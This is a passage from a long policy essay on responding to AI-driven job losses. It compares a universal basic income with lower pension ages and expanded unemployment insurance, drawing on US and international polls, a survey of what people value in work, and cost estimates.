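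European governments have used the same method. Germany is raising its standard retirement age from 65 to 67 by 2031. Denmark links its pension age to life expectancy, and in May 2025 its parliament voted 81 to 21 to raise it to 70 in 2040. France moved faster, and in 2023, after huge protests, President Macron's government forced through a rise in the minimum age from 62 to 64 without a final vote in the National Assembly. Parliament suspended the increase in late 2025.

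These cases fit the theory that people resist visible losses. Pensions are hard to cut for people who draw them or soon will, but much easier to cut for people decades from retirement. With a UBI, governments would have fewer chances to limit cuts to future recipients, because most people would already be receiving it.

### When targeted programmes grew faster

Greenstein, who founded a research group that campaigns for many targeted programmes, had already disputed Skocpol's view that programmes only for the poor rarely last. The 2022 paper tested that view against federal spending from 1979 to 2019.

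Adjusted for inflation and population, spending on the main targeted programmes grew by 280 percent. Spending on Social Security, Medicare and unemployment insurance together grew by 154 percent, although the population was ageing. Food stamps, the earned income tax credit and Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, all expanded greatly.

Spending is an imperfect measure of political strength, since Medicaid's budget also rises when health care becomes more expensive. But Greenstein lists many laws that extended eligibility. The programmes that grew had usually spread from the very poor to working families and part of the middle class. They also gave food, health care or tax credits instead of a monthly cheque.

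Real spending on cash welfare, through AFDC and its successor, fell by 78 percent between 1993 and 2016. Unemployment insurance is not means-tested and requires a work record, yet it reached only 27 percent of unemployed people in an average month from 2011 to 2019. Greenstein concludes that comparing Social Security with welfare confuses whether a benefit goes to people at all income levels with whether recipients have worked or can reasonably be expected to work.

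Congress has since cut Medicaid and food stamps, which Greenstein considered strong programmes. The 2025 law that gave older people a tax deduction also reduced federal spending on the two programmes by around $1 trillion over ten years, partly through stricter work requirements for adults under 65.

The cases can be sorted by age and by whether recipients need a record of work or contributions:

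| Recipients | Record required | No record required |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly old people | Social Security: large increases until 1972, cuts in 1977 and 1983 | New Zealand's pension: lasting support, but a higher pension age |
| Mainly people under 65 | US unemployment insurance: reaches a small share of the unemployed | US cash welfare: severe cuts. Alaska's dividend: survived, with smaller payments |

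Programmes for old people did better than most of the others whether or not they required contributions, which supports the experimental evidence that age matters a good deal. But the table contains only five programmes, from two countries, and researchers study them because they already know how each one turned out. Adding Iran's near-universal cash payments, which inflation eroded after 2010, would make universal cash look weaker, while adding the US Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act would do the same for benefits for old people. Congress passed that expansion of health insurance in 1988 and repealed it the next year, after better-off pensioners objected to paying for it.

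### Organised recipients, earmarked taxes and automatic increases

Organised recipients can help a benefit grow as well as protect it. The Townsend movement pressed Congress before Social Security had paid any pensions, and public employees campaigned for years for the Fairness Act. A small group with a clear grievance can achieve more than a much larger group that has only just begun to receive money, such as the parents of 61 million children in 2021. Other groups may also defend a benefit. Greenstein notes that hospitals and state governments support Medicaid because they too receive money from it. Cash programmes rarely have such allies, and a UBI would probably have few.

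An earmarked tax helps a programme that runs a surplus, because the surplus seems to belong to the programme's members. When reserves shrink, it creates a deadline. Social Security can't pay full benefits once its reserves are gone, and that threat pushed Congress to act in 1983. Earmarking also gives weak protection when states set the tax. Taxes on employers fund regular unemployment benefits, and states have reason to keep those taxes low because they compete for business.

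Since 1975, automatic indexation has raised pensions with prices unless Congress votes to stop it, whereas before then pensions lost value until Congress voted to raise them. The original formula, passed in 1972, counted inflation twice for future retirees. If the formula paid 40 percent of earnings and wages and prices both rose by 10 percent, the law would raise the percentage to 44 and apply it to the higher wages. For a worker with initial earnings of $1,000 a month, the pension would rise from $400 to $484, when $440 would have kept up with inflation. Congress corrected this in 1977, and DeWitt attributes about three-quarters of that law's long-term savings to lower benefits.

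SSI payments rise with prices, but the limit on recipients' savings doesn't. Congress last raised that limit in 1989, to $2,000 for a single person, so inflation has made the programme steadily stricter without a vote. The federal grant for cash welfare has stayed almost frozen in dollars since 1996, so inflation has also eroded its value. A UBI that began without indexation could shrink in the same way, without a vote to cut it.

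## Surveys on how to share the gains and losses from AI

About six in ten American voters support a UBI when a pollster says that technology companies would pay for it, roughly twice the share in recent general polls. But even more people want to spend such money on unemployment insurance, retraining or new jobs, and most prefer jobs to cash when they have to choose. These surveys mostly compare a UBI with help for people of working age, so they are better evidence about unemployment insurance than about pensions.

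### Support for a UBI when technology companies pay

The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes a UBI, worked with Rasmussen Reports to ask voters about taxing technology companies to provide one for every American, including people who had not lost a job. *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming*, by two Heartland researchers in The Western Journal, reports that 62 percent were in favour, the highest figure among these surveys. Among conservatives, 60 percent were in favour and only 16 percent were strongly opposed. By contrast, 17 percent of Republicans supported a UBI in the Manhattan Institute's general poll.

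Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, got a similar result in July 2026 when it asked voters about a tax on AI companies and varied what the money would pay for.

| Use of a tax on AI companies | Support |
|---|---|
| Job training for displaced workers | 74% |
| Job creation | 74% |
| Expanded unemployment insurance | 70% |
| UBI | 59% |

AI companies would pay the tax in all four versions, so the differences probably come from how the government would use the money, although some people may have imagined a larger tax for a UBI. Unemployment insurance leads a UBI by 11 points, while expanding Social Security leads a UBI by at least 29 points in general polls. The first lead may be smaller because unemployment insurance is less popular than pensions, but a tax that few voters expect to pay also removes one of the main objections to a UBI.

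The UBI advocate Scott Santens replied to Data for Progress that a UBI was the only option listed that would help people who keep their jobs but earn less. The poll suggests that helping these people too doesn't increase support for a UBI.

A poll of working-class voters found almost the same support for unemployment benefits. According to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, 69 percent wanted to tax large companies that replace workers with AI and put the money into an unemployment fund. That was the least popular idea in the poll, while 84 percent supported free training for displaced workers and 79 percent supported rules requiring companies to share productivity gains through better pay, better benefits and shorter hours.

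One survey found no such lead for unemployment insurance. For Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults marked every policy they would ask for:

- 39.9 percent chose a tax on AI companies and data centres, with the revenue paid to all Americans as a dividend.
- 37.3 percent chose free retraining for all workers.
- 36.3 percent chose easier access to unemployment benefits.

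The margin of error is 3.1 points, so the three options are nearly tied. But only the dividend came with a tax on AI companies, which may have attracted people who cared more about the tax than the payment. The unemployment option also included removing the work record requirement as an example, which deservingness theory predicts would make the benefit less popular. The result is therefore weak evidence that Americans like equal payments as much as ordinary unemployment insurance.

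### CSAIP's survey of 79 policies

Most of these polls asked people for an immediate reaction. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP) instead tested whether support lasts after people hear an opposing argument. Its founders include the pollster David Shor and several people with experience in Democratic politics. *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* says they aim to push policymakers, especially progressives, to prepare for the economic effects of advanced AI.

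CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 policies that CSAIP tested with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read a very short argument for a policy and another against it, then had to support or oppose it, with no "undecided" option. CSAIP ranks the policies by net support. Because everyone takes a side, net support of 40 points means 70 percent are in favour and 30 percent against.

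Of the 79 policies, 61 had more support than opposition. Net support was at least 15 points (a split of 57.5 to 42.5 or better) for 48 policies, and at least 40 points for the top 12. Respondents therefore supported a wide range of government action even after reading an argument against it.

CSAIP divided the policies into four areas, and those on jobs and workforce training had significantly more support than those on income support, taxation or ownership. Retraining, compensation for workers affected by automation and a stronger existing safety net all did well, as did policies that made AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. CSAIP's summary does not single out a UBI or pensions, but respondents' preference for help with work matches the results from Data for Progress.

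Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 (65 percent) had majority support. If CSAIP counted majorities in the same way throughout, 30 of the 31 policies that didn't mention AI must have had majority support. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning AI, though, because the two groups contain different policies. CSAIP included ordinary economic proposals to show baseline support, and some of them may have been popular for years.

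A one-sentence argument is much weaker than a real campaign. CSAIP describes the scores as a first reading and warns that some policies large enough to deal with the disruption would struggle to win public support. It also says it does not endorse policies just because they are popular.

### Why support for a UBI varies so much

Support for a UBI ranges from 23 to 62 percent across the main American polls. The polls differ in whether the question includes a reason for the payment and in who would fund it.

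| Poll | Support for a UBI | Reason given | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 2025 | 23% | None | Not stated |
| Manhattan Institute, 2026 | 32% | None | The government, at significant cost |
| Pew Research Center, 2020 | 45% | None | Not stated |
| Gallup, before the current AI boom | 48%, for displaced workers only | Job losses from AI | Asked separately |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | 59% | Part of a set of AI policies | AI companies |
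| The Western Journal, on the Heartland poll | 62% | Job losses from AI | Technology companies |

Support for a UBI varies between polls partly because of their wording and answer options. AP-NORC let people say they neither favoured nor opposed a UBI. It also told respondents that everyone would get the money without work requirements, a detail its published summary leaves out. But even among people who took a side, support was at least 20 points lower in the AP-NORC and Manhattan Institute polls than in the Data for Progress and Heartland polls.

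The best evidence that support depends on who pays comes from the old poll by Gallup and Northeastern University. They asked about a "universal basic income" for workers who lose their jobs because of AI, although a payment limited to those workers isn't universal. Forty-eight percent supported the payment and 52 percent opposed it. Among supporters, 80 percent said companies should pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46 percent would pay higher taxes themselves. So only about 22 percent of all adults (0.46 × 48) both supported the payment and were willing to help fund it.

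The same people gave those two answers about the same programme, so the difference must have something to do with who pays. When asked about Social Security, people also tended to favour taxes that others would pay.

In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, the polling firm behind CSAIP's survey, asked how the government should fund a programme to protect workers from AI. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 49 percent preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, while 27 percent preferred a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Support for the AI tax was similar among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 (50 percent) and those who voted for Kamala Harris (47 percent). But most people would pay neither tax directly, so the question couldn't measure how much they would be willing to pay themselves.

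It is harder to tell how much blaming AI for job losses affects support. Gallup did so without naming a payer in its main question and found 48 percent support, close to the 45 percent Pew found without mentioning AI or a payer. This suggests that blaming AI adds little by itself. But the polls were years apart and Gallup's payment went to fewer people, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Both polls that found a majority for a UBI mentioned AI together with a tax on technology companies, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

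Mentioning AI can affect how people answer. Blue Rose Research found that 56 percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job because of AI in the next year, while 52 percent were concerned about a job loss for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because job losses for any reason include those caused by AI. The word "AI" probably makes the danger easier to picture.

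The published accounts of the Data for Progress and Heartland questions include no argument against a UBI. This probably also matters, because earlier experiments found that criticism moves opinion on a UBI more than praise does. Support in both polls might therefore fall during a campaign, but the polls can't show by how much. A before-and-after design like CSAIP's is better suited to measuring that drop.

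A progressive organisation and a free-market one got results only three points apart, so the sponsors' politics don't easily explain the high figures. However, a sponsor can benefit from a high figure even if it dislikes the policy. Heartland's researchers used their figure to warn readers who value limited government.

The sponsor is a bigger concern with Blue Rose's March report, which ends with evidence on which messages about AI win votes for Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the report a Democratic Party messaging document and argues that readers should interpret all its results accordingly. This criticism is fair for questions such as whether the economy is "rigged for the elite", but it applies less to the finding that few people want direct income support, because Democrats are more favourable to a UBI than Republicans are.

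None of these polls specifies how much money the tax would raise or how large the UBI would be. A poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026 found support for both a jobs guarantee and a UBI if AI does serious damage. But in the magazine's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, notes that a UBI could mean $15,000 or $50,000 a year, and says that public opinion on AI is still forming. Only 6 percent of voters in the poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

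### Jobs or cash

A jobs guarantee, a public commitment to offer paid work to anyone who wants it, is the main alternative to a UBI in surveys about AI. Guaranteed work was far more popular than cash in Gallup's 1968 poll, and people give similar answers when asked about AI. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans which approach the government should prioritise to protect people from AI job losses.

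| Priority | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating good-paying jobs | 54% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Providing direct income support | 17% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Neither | 15% | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| Not sure | 14% | 13% | 15% | 15% |

Respondents chose jobs over cash by more than three to one. Harris voters chose income support only 8 percentage points more often than Trump voters did, whereas Democrats and Republicans were 34 points apart on a UBI in the Manhattan Institute's poll. Many Democrats who support a UBI seem to regard it as a second choice.

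The job option was more generous, though. Blue Rose described the jobs as "good-paying" and the income support as enough to meet "basic needs", so someone who cared only about money would also choose the job. People could choose only one priority, and the question didn't mention that a government might have to create millions of jobs.

An earlier Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 Americans about a more extreme future, in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that people preferred a jobs guarantee to a UBI even in that future. He concludes that policymakers should spend more time designing a jobs guarantee.

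Younger and older people were more likely to prefer a job guarantee over a UBI, while middle-aged people were more evenly split. The preference among younger people is surprising because adults under 35 are the strongest supporters of a UBI in general polls. Both results can be true if young people like a UBI but would rather have a job. Fewer than 30 percent of them thought it would be good for AI to do most of the work so that people could pursue their interests. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned more towards a UBI than other groups.

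Some people ask for UBI when they can answer in their own words. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* finds that these answers come mainly from younger voters and Democrats, who are also UBI's main supporters in ordinary polls.

In a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris, workers supported training, notice of layoffs and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. This does not show that they reject cash, since a person can want both. A commentary on the poll in Fortune (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence allows when it concludes that workers want help with the transition, "not a check to sit it out".

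The preference for jobs also appears outside the United States, though less strongly. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, and the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the wealth from AI, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52 percent preferred a society with guaranteed jobs, shorter hours and better conditions, while 39 percent preferred one with a guaranteed income in which work was no longer central. In North America, 47 percent preferred the society with guaranteed jobs and 41 percent the one with a guaranteed income. The participants were internet users recruited online, and two-thirds were under 35, so these figures are not national averages.

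Supporters of guaranteed jobs talked mostly about purpose, identity and contact with other people. Some also feared that others would become idle, but participants disagreed much more about this. Agreement with one statement that guaranteed income would encourage laziness and corruption ranged from 10 percent among Buddhists to 75 percent among Indonesians. Many participants were defending an ideal of work rather than their own jobs, as only 27 percent said their current job met their own definition of a good one. Financially insecure people also preferred guaranteed jobs, except those who disliked their current jobs, who were evenly divided.

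### What people would accept in place of work

People who value work for its own sake may see even a generous cash payment as a poor substitute. Julian Jacobs, of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, tested this in *What is Work For?* (2026) with a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported the study, and the polling organisation More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026.

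Jacobs starts with a model of the guaranteed income that would persuade someone to stop working:

Required income = current pay + (non-monetary value of working − non-monetary value of not working)

Jacobs puts a dollar value on the part in brackets. Suppose a nurse earns $5,000 a month, and the purpose and company the job provides are worth $1,000 a month more to them than anything time off would offer. The nurse would need $6,000 a month, or 120 percent of current pay, to leave. Someone who worked only for the money would leave for $5,000.

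Respondents rated how important various aspects of work were to them, and Jacobs sorted 6,224 of them by what they valued most.

| What the worker values most | Share in all four countries | Share in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The work itself: purpose, learning, contribution | 33% | 34% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 38% |
| Community at work | 23% | 18% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 11% |

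The 26 percent figure probably underestimates how many people care about pay as much as anything else. About a third of the classified workers gave their top score to two or three categories, and Jacobs resolved each tie in favour of the category that fewer workers rated so highly. Pay and benefits got the maximum score most often, so they lost ties at that level. Jacobs found consistent results without this rule.

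Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay, but 20 percent said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of their pay. The share who would refuse the higher offer was similar among low, middle and high earners, at 21, 18 and 22 percent. Low-paid workers are therefore no easier to compensate, relative to their pay, than well-paid ones.

The median worker motivated mainly by pay would leave their job for 70 percent of their pay, compared with 80 percent for those who valued the work itself and 60 percent for those motivated by status. A typical worker who loves the work and earns $5,000 a month would therefore give it up for $4,000. By the logic of Jacobs's equation, time off must be worth $1,000 a month more to that person than the job's non-monetary rewards. People attached to their work ask for more, but for most the difference is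 small. After accounting for income, occupation and other differences, workers who valued the work itself asked for only about two percentage points more than those motivated by pay, or five to six points more when Jacobs included the people who refused every offer.

These results make it unlikely that love of work is the whole reason Americans prefer jobs to cash. Of the four countries, the United States had the largest share of workers motivated by pay. The size of the payment may matter more than love of work. At the average American wage, 70 percent of pay is about $4,250 a month, more than four times the $1,000 in Andrew Yang's plan. Most full-time workers would earn more from a new job than from the UBIs that politicians have proposed.

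People may also judge others more strictly than themselves, and object to a neighbour taking money they would happily take. They would have some grounds for suspicion, since 79 percent of survey respondents motivated by pay said they would spend their time on leisure or travel. But 57 percent of those who valued the work itself would volunteer or care for others, and 55 percent of those motivated by status would look for another job or start a business.

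The study measured what people would accept in return for leaving their jobs. It didn't directly measure support for a UBI, which would let people keep both the job and the money. The 20 percent who would never leave have no reason to reject a UBI on those terms. However, someone whose job AI has already eliminated can't keep both. Jacobs concludes that a basic income might be necessary after a large loss of jobs but would not replace everything those workers had lost.

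Workers who thought AI was likely to automate their jobs would accept less money to leave them. The amount they required fell by two to four percentage points of pay for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat, and it fell more steeply among people who valued the work itself or their community at work. Fear of AI may make people more willing to accept an income instead of a job, but Jacobs warns that the cause is uncertain, because pessimistic people might both expect automation and settle for less.

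### Shares in AI companies

Many Americans who prefer jobs to a UBI still want everyone to share the profits from AI. In the Blue Rose survey that Ramamurti describes, a plurality said every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems, and even more wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more favourable to private ownership, but they too preferred broad sharing.

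Americans did not reject an equal share of profits, even though it would go to the same people as a UBI and require just as little of them. Their answers suggest that they object less to paying everyone than to cash as a replacement for work, and that they might accept it as an addition to a wage. Calling the money a return on shared property may also increase support, although experiments with the name "freedom dividend" found no significant effect.

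People who support sharing in general may not support a specific plan. Cawley (2026) reports in *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* that support is growing among American employees for making AI companies put half of their stock into a public wealth fund. But in CSAIP's survey, ownership policies did significantly worse than jobs and training after people read both arguments. CSAIP notes that people are less familiar with ownership policies.

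People also disagree about why they should get a share. In the Collective Intelligence Project survey, 46 percent said AI's benefits should be shared because AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32 percent thought of the money as compensation for lost jobs, and 13 percent as payment for the use of people's data. The first reason gives everyone a claim, including people who have never had a job, so it could answer the reciprocity objection to a UBI. Compensation for lost jobs is closer to unemployment insurance, because only displaced workers would qualify.

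Even so, 55 percent of participants would give larger amounts to fewer people in genuine need if money were limited. Support for cash depended on the question. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services and only 10 percent chose cash. But 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, while 9 percent chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, since 56 percent distrusted their own government.

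## Using social insurance to respond to AI job losses

Full Social Security pensions from age 62 would cost the United States very roughly $470 billion a year, and full pensions from 55 about $1.1 trillion. A UBI of $1,000 a month for every adult would cost about $3.2 trillion. Lowering the pension age would be cheaper than a UBI and would probably start out more popular, but it would not help a 30-year-old who lost a job to AI. It would also depend on a payroll tax that AI may shrink and a trust fund that is due to run out in 2032. Larger unemployment benefits would help displaced workers of all ages for less money, but not people who keep their jobs at lower pay.

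### Four ways to build on existing benefits

Unemployment insurance is the most direct response to job loss. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for repairing it instead of building a UBI. Every state already has a scheme, and it pays whoever loses work, so nobody has to predict which jobs will go. Such predictions have often been wrong. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, similarly argues that well-established welfare-state policies can deal with AI's effects on incomes.

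Unemployment insurance has large gaps, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, a total of $3,300, which is less than two and a half weeks of the average wage. Contractors, gig workers and many part-time employees don't qualify. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, is working on a bill to give extra income support to workers who lose their jobs to AI and retrain.

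Critics fear a repeat of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary programme for people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance. In the New York Post's *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), a writer from the American Enterprise Institute says that 36 percent of the programme's payments were improper. A UBI would leave less room for false claims, since applicants would not have to prove a past job. It would still attract identity thieves, who took half of the pandemic programme's payments in Illinois, according to a state audit.

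Another option is to lower the pension age. Cameron (2017), a technology writer, proposed that governments do this when jobs become scarce, and suggested lowering the age for a full American pension to 62 in stages. In *Let's retire at 55*, the Texas trade unionist Gene Lantz proposes lowering it to 55 or even 50 and taxing the profits from AI to pay for it.

Both expect younger people to get the jobs that older people leave, but a 12-country research project led by Jonathan Gruber and David Wise found no evidence that keeping older people in work reduced employment among the young. Older workers also spend their wages, which helps create other jobs. The project's finding might not hold if AI sharply limited the number of jobs left for humans, which is the situation Cameron had in mind.

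Congress has lowered the pension age to fight unemployment before. In 1961, just after a recession, it let men claim Social Security at 62 instead of 65, as women already could. People who claimed early got permanently smaller pensions, so the change cost little in the long run. Paying full pensions from 62 would cost far more.

*How the 'tech titans' can save Social Security* (Matthews, 2025) proposes putting AI revenue into a retirement account for everyone. At 60 or 65, people would choose between the account and their ordinary pension. To draw the average Social Security benefit of $1,943 a month for 20 years, a retiree would need about $381,000, assuming interest of 2 percent above inflation. Even with returns of 4 percent above inflation, the government would have to deposit about $4,000 a year into each account for 40 years to reach that sum. The accounts could eventually relieve Social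 Security, but someone who lost a job at 35 couldn't withdraw the money for at least 25 years.

The last proposal is closest to UBI. The Nation's 2019 *Economic Security Should Be Lifelong* describes a plan for the Social Security Administration to send a monthly payment to everyone with a Social Security card, while keeping existing pensions and unemployment insurance. A 12.4 percent tax on dividends, interest, rent and other unearned income, together with fees on polluters and financial firms, would fund payments of about $200 a month per person.

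Having the Social Security Administration make the payments would avoid the need for a new agency, and keeping pensions intact might reassure older voters. However, recipients would not have contributed. In an experiment, calling a UBI "Social Security for All" did not significantly increase conservative support, so the payments would probably have to win support without relying on their association with Social Security.

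### The case for a UBI, and the case for work

Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed a UBI, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Supporters argue that AI is changing the labour market faster than existing programmes can respond. Basic Income Earth Network (2026) cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which US employers blamed AI for 38,579 of the job cuts they announced in May 2026, or 40 percent of the total, and for 87,714 in the first five months of the year.

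Those numbers are rising quickly, but on their own they are a better argument for a targeted benefit than for a UBI. Paying half the average wage for a year to all 87,714 people would cost about $3.2 billion, one-thousandth of the cost of a $1,000-a-month UBI. The employers' count may also include some jobs that AI did not eliminate.

The better argument for a UBI is that AI can reduce people's pay without eliminating their jobs. Suppose a translator earns the average wage of $72,800, then has to take a 30 percent pay cut because clients can use AI. Unemployment insurance would generally pay nothing, because the translator still has a full-time job. A lower pension age would help only if the translator were old enough to qualify. A UBI of $12,000 a year would replace more than half of the $21,840 loss, before counting any new taxes.

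Even plans that try to account for falling pay can miss it. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes a tax on company shares that would start only in a severe crisis and fund payments to adults. An index of job disruption would trigger it:

Index = (100 − E) + U + 2 × (inflation − wage growth) × E ÷ 100

E is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, and U measures underemployment. The index is normally about 22, and the tax would start if it stayed above 37 for six months. With E at 80 and U at 3, wages would have to fall behind prices by nearly 9 percentage points a year to trigger the tax. If wages fell behind by 3 percent a year for a decade, workers would lose about a quarter of their purchasing power without the payments ever starting.

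Other critics of a UBI would rather spend the money on jobs. Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, argues in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* that equal payments waste money on people who don't need them and ignore the value of work. Sperling would instead fund jobs such as caring for disabled people and counselling students. Twenty million jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year. Sperling estimates that the government could add childcare payments, wage bonuses and help for 50 million displaced workers, and still spend about $1 trillion less than on a UBI.

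Twenty million jobs would be about one for every nine people who now pay Social Security tax. A government would have to recruit, train and manage the workers, many of whom might not suit care work. But in a 2026 poll, Americans preferred jobs to income support by more than three to one. Representative Greg Casar of Texas also wants to tax AI and create jobs, and he sees any delay in layoffs as a benefit of the tax.

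In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm oppose expanding unemployment assistance or guaranteed incomes, arguing that such programmes have failed in the past and could leave millions of people idle. Sperling's objection is narrower, because his plan includes wage insurance and a stronger safety net for people who work.

### What a UBI and earlier pensions would cost

Paying 270 million adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year. The estimates for earlier pensions assume about 4 million people at each year of age from 50 to 66, and give everyone newly eligible the average Social Security benefit of $1,943 a month:

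Full pensions from 62: 5 × 4 million × $1,943 × 12 = $466 billion

Full pensions from 55: 12 × 4 million × $1,943 × 12 = $1.12 trillion

Rainey (2026) reports in *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* that the payroll tax raised $1.32 trillion in 2025. The tax rate is 12.4 percent, so each percentage point brings in about $106 billion.

| Scheme | Adults eligible for full payment | Extra cost per year | Equivalent payroll tax increase |
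|---|---|---|---|
| Full pension from 67 (present law) | 20% | None | None |
| Full pension from 62 | 28% | $466 billion | 4.4 points |
| Full pension from 60 | 31% | $653 billion | 6.1 points |
| Full pension from 55 | 38% | $1.12 trillion | 10.5 points |
| Full pension from 50 | 46% | $1.59 trillion | 14.9 points |
| UBI of $1,000 a month | 100% | $3.24 trillion | 30.4 points |

The pension estimates are too high for the first few years, because many people under 67 already draw a reduced pension or disability benefits, and some haven't worked long enough to qualify. Later costs could be higher, because people who now accept a reduced pension would get the full amount for life. An average-wage worker retiring at 62 would get $2,718 a month instead of $1,902. Payroll tax revenue would also fall by about $90 billion a year for every ten million average-wage workers who stopped working.

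It would already be hard to persuade taxpayers to fund full pensions from 62. If workers and employers split the cost equally, the average worker would pay about $1,600 a year. In Cato's poll, 77 percent rejected a $1,300 tax even to avoid a cut in existing benefits.

Unemployment insurance is cheaper than a lower pension age because it pays only people who are out of work. Paying ten million unemployed people half the average wage for a year would cost $364 billion, less than full pensions from 62. Cameron complained that most UBI payments would go to people who still had jobs, and a lower pension age has the same problem within the age group it covers.

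### When a pension starts to resemble a UBI

Lowering the pension age by one year adds about $93 billion to the annual cost. At that rate, the extra cost would equal the UBI's cost when the pension age reached the early thirties. Most adults would then be eligible, and each would get nearly twice as much as under the UBI.

The rules on work could make a pension resemble a UBI much sooner. Until full retirement age, Social Security withholds some benefits from people who claim early and earn more than a set limit. If Congress lowered that age to 55 and changed nothing else, people could draw a full pension at 55 and keep a full-time job. The pension would then be a basic income for older people, except that it would require ten years of past work.

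Congress could require pension recipients to stop working, which would reduce the cost and open up more jobs. But the pension would then pay healthy people not to work, much as the Townsend Plan would have done in the 1930s.

Unemployment insurance can also be expanded toward a UBI. One reader of The Argument objected that six months of benefits would be inadequate if AI eliminated nearly all jobs. Removing the time limit and the requirements to apply for work and to have had a job would solve that problem, but the reader pointed out that the result would be a UBI. These changes would also remove the conditions that help make unemployment insurance popular.

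### Workers who would miss out

Young workers would gain least from earlier pensions. Someone who starts work at 22 and permanently loses it at 32 might have just the ten years of work needed to qualify. If they earned average wages in each of those years and none afterwards, their pension at 67 would be about $1,332 a month in today's terms. That is nearly half the pension for a full career, but they would have to wait 35 years for it. Even if Congress lowered the full pension age to 55, they would still wait 23 years.

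Unemployment insurance has shorter qualifying periods, but recent graduates usually can't meet them, as The New York Times notes. Congress could waive the work-history requirement for people entering the labour market, or count some months of unemployment as paid work to protect displaced workers' future pensions. Germany does something similar by paying pension contributions for people on unemployment insurance. Such credits would make the system fairer to people whose careers AI interrupts, but they would further weaken the link between benefits and what each person had paid in.

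An earlier pension would be more useful to older workers, and there is some evidence that AI is already affecting them. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) compares people aged 55 and over before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. It scores occupations from 0 to 100 by how well AI can perform their tasks, then measures how often people stopped working within a year.

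Before the launch, an 18-point higher score went with a 0.55-percentage-point lower chance of stopping work. That advantage shrank by 0.50 points afterwards, so it nearly disappeared. The predicted changes were largest in highly exposed jobs:

| Occupation | Stopped working within a year, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

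The study adjusted for education, pay and other differences, but something besides AI may have affected the same occupations. Sanzenbacher suggests cuts to government research funding as one possible cause. The increase was clearest among people who became unemployed, with no significant rise in the number who said they had retired. Better unemployment benefits would therefore suit many of these workers more than an early pension would.

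The results still weaken the case for raising the retirement age. In *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, Sanzenbacher (2026) discusses a proposal to raise it only for the top 40 percent of earners, who have usually found it easier to work longer but are also the most exposed to AI.

### Whether voters would treat a 55-year-old as a pensioner

Voters may expect a healthy 55-year-old to look for another job, just as respondents in the Dutch experiment expected unemployed people to. A pension that started at 55 would therefore lose part of the advantage that age gives existing pensions, even if its recipients had contributed for 30 years.

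The 2025 budget law that gave people aged 65 and over a tax deduction also extended the time limit on food stamps for adults without work to those aged 55 to 64. Legislators evidently still expected people in their late fifties to work, though the comparison with a contributory pension isn't exact because food stamps are means-tested.

Voters' ideas about retirement can change, however. New Zealanders became used to a pension from 60, and the French protested against raising the minimum age from 62. A sudden loss of jobs to AI would also make it harder to blame older workers for being unemployed. But the French were defending a pension age they already had, and Americans might be less willing to pay for a new one.

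Lowering the pension age would be fairer in one way, because it would give people with shorter lives more years of benefits. The advocacy group NCPSSM cites a 2016 government report finding that men earning about $20,000 a year could lose up to 14 percent of their lifetime Social Security benefits because they die younger than average, while men earning $80,000 could gain 18 percent. High earners would still get larger monthly payments if the pension age were lowered.

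### A shrinking payroll tax

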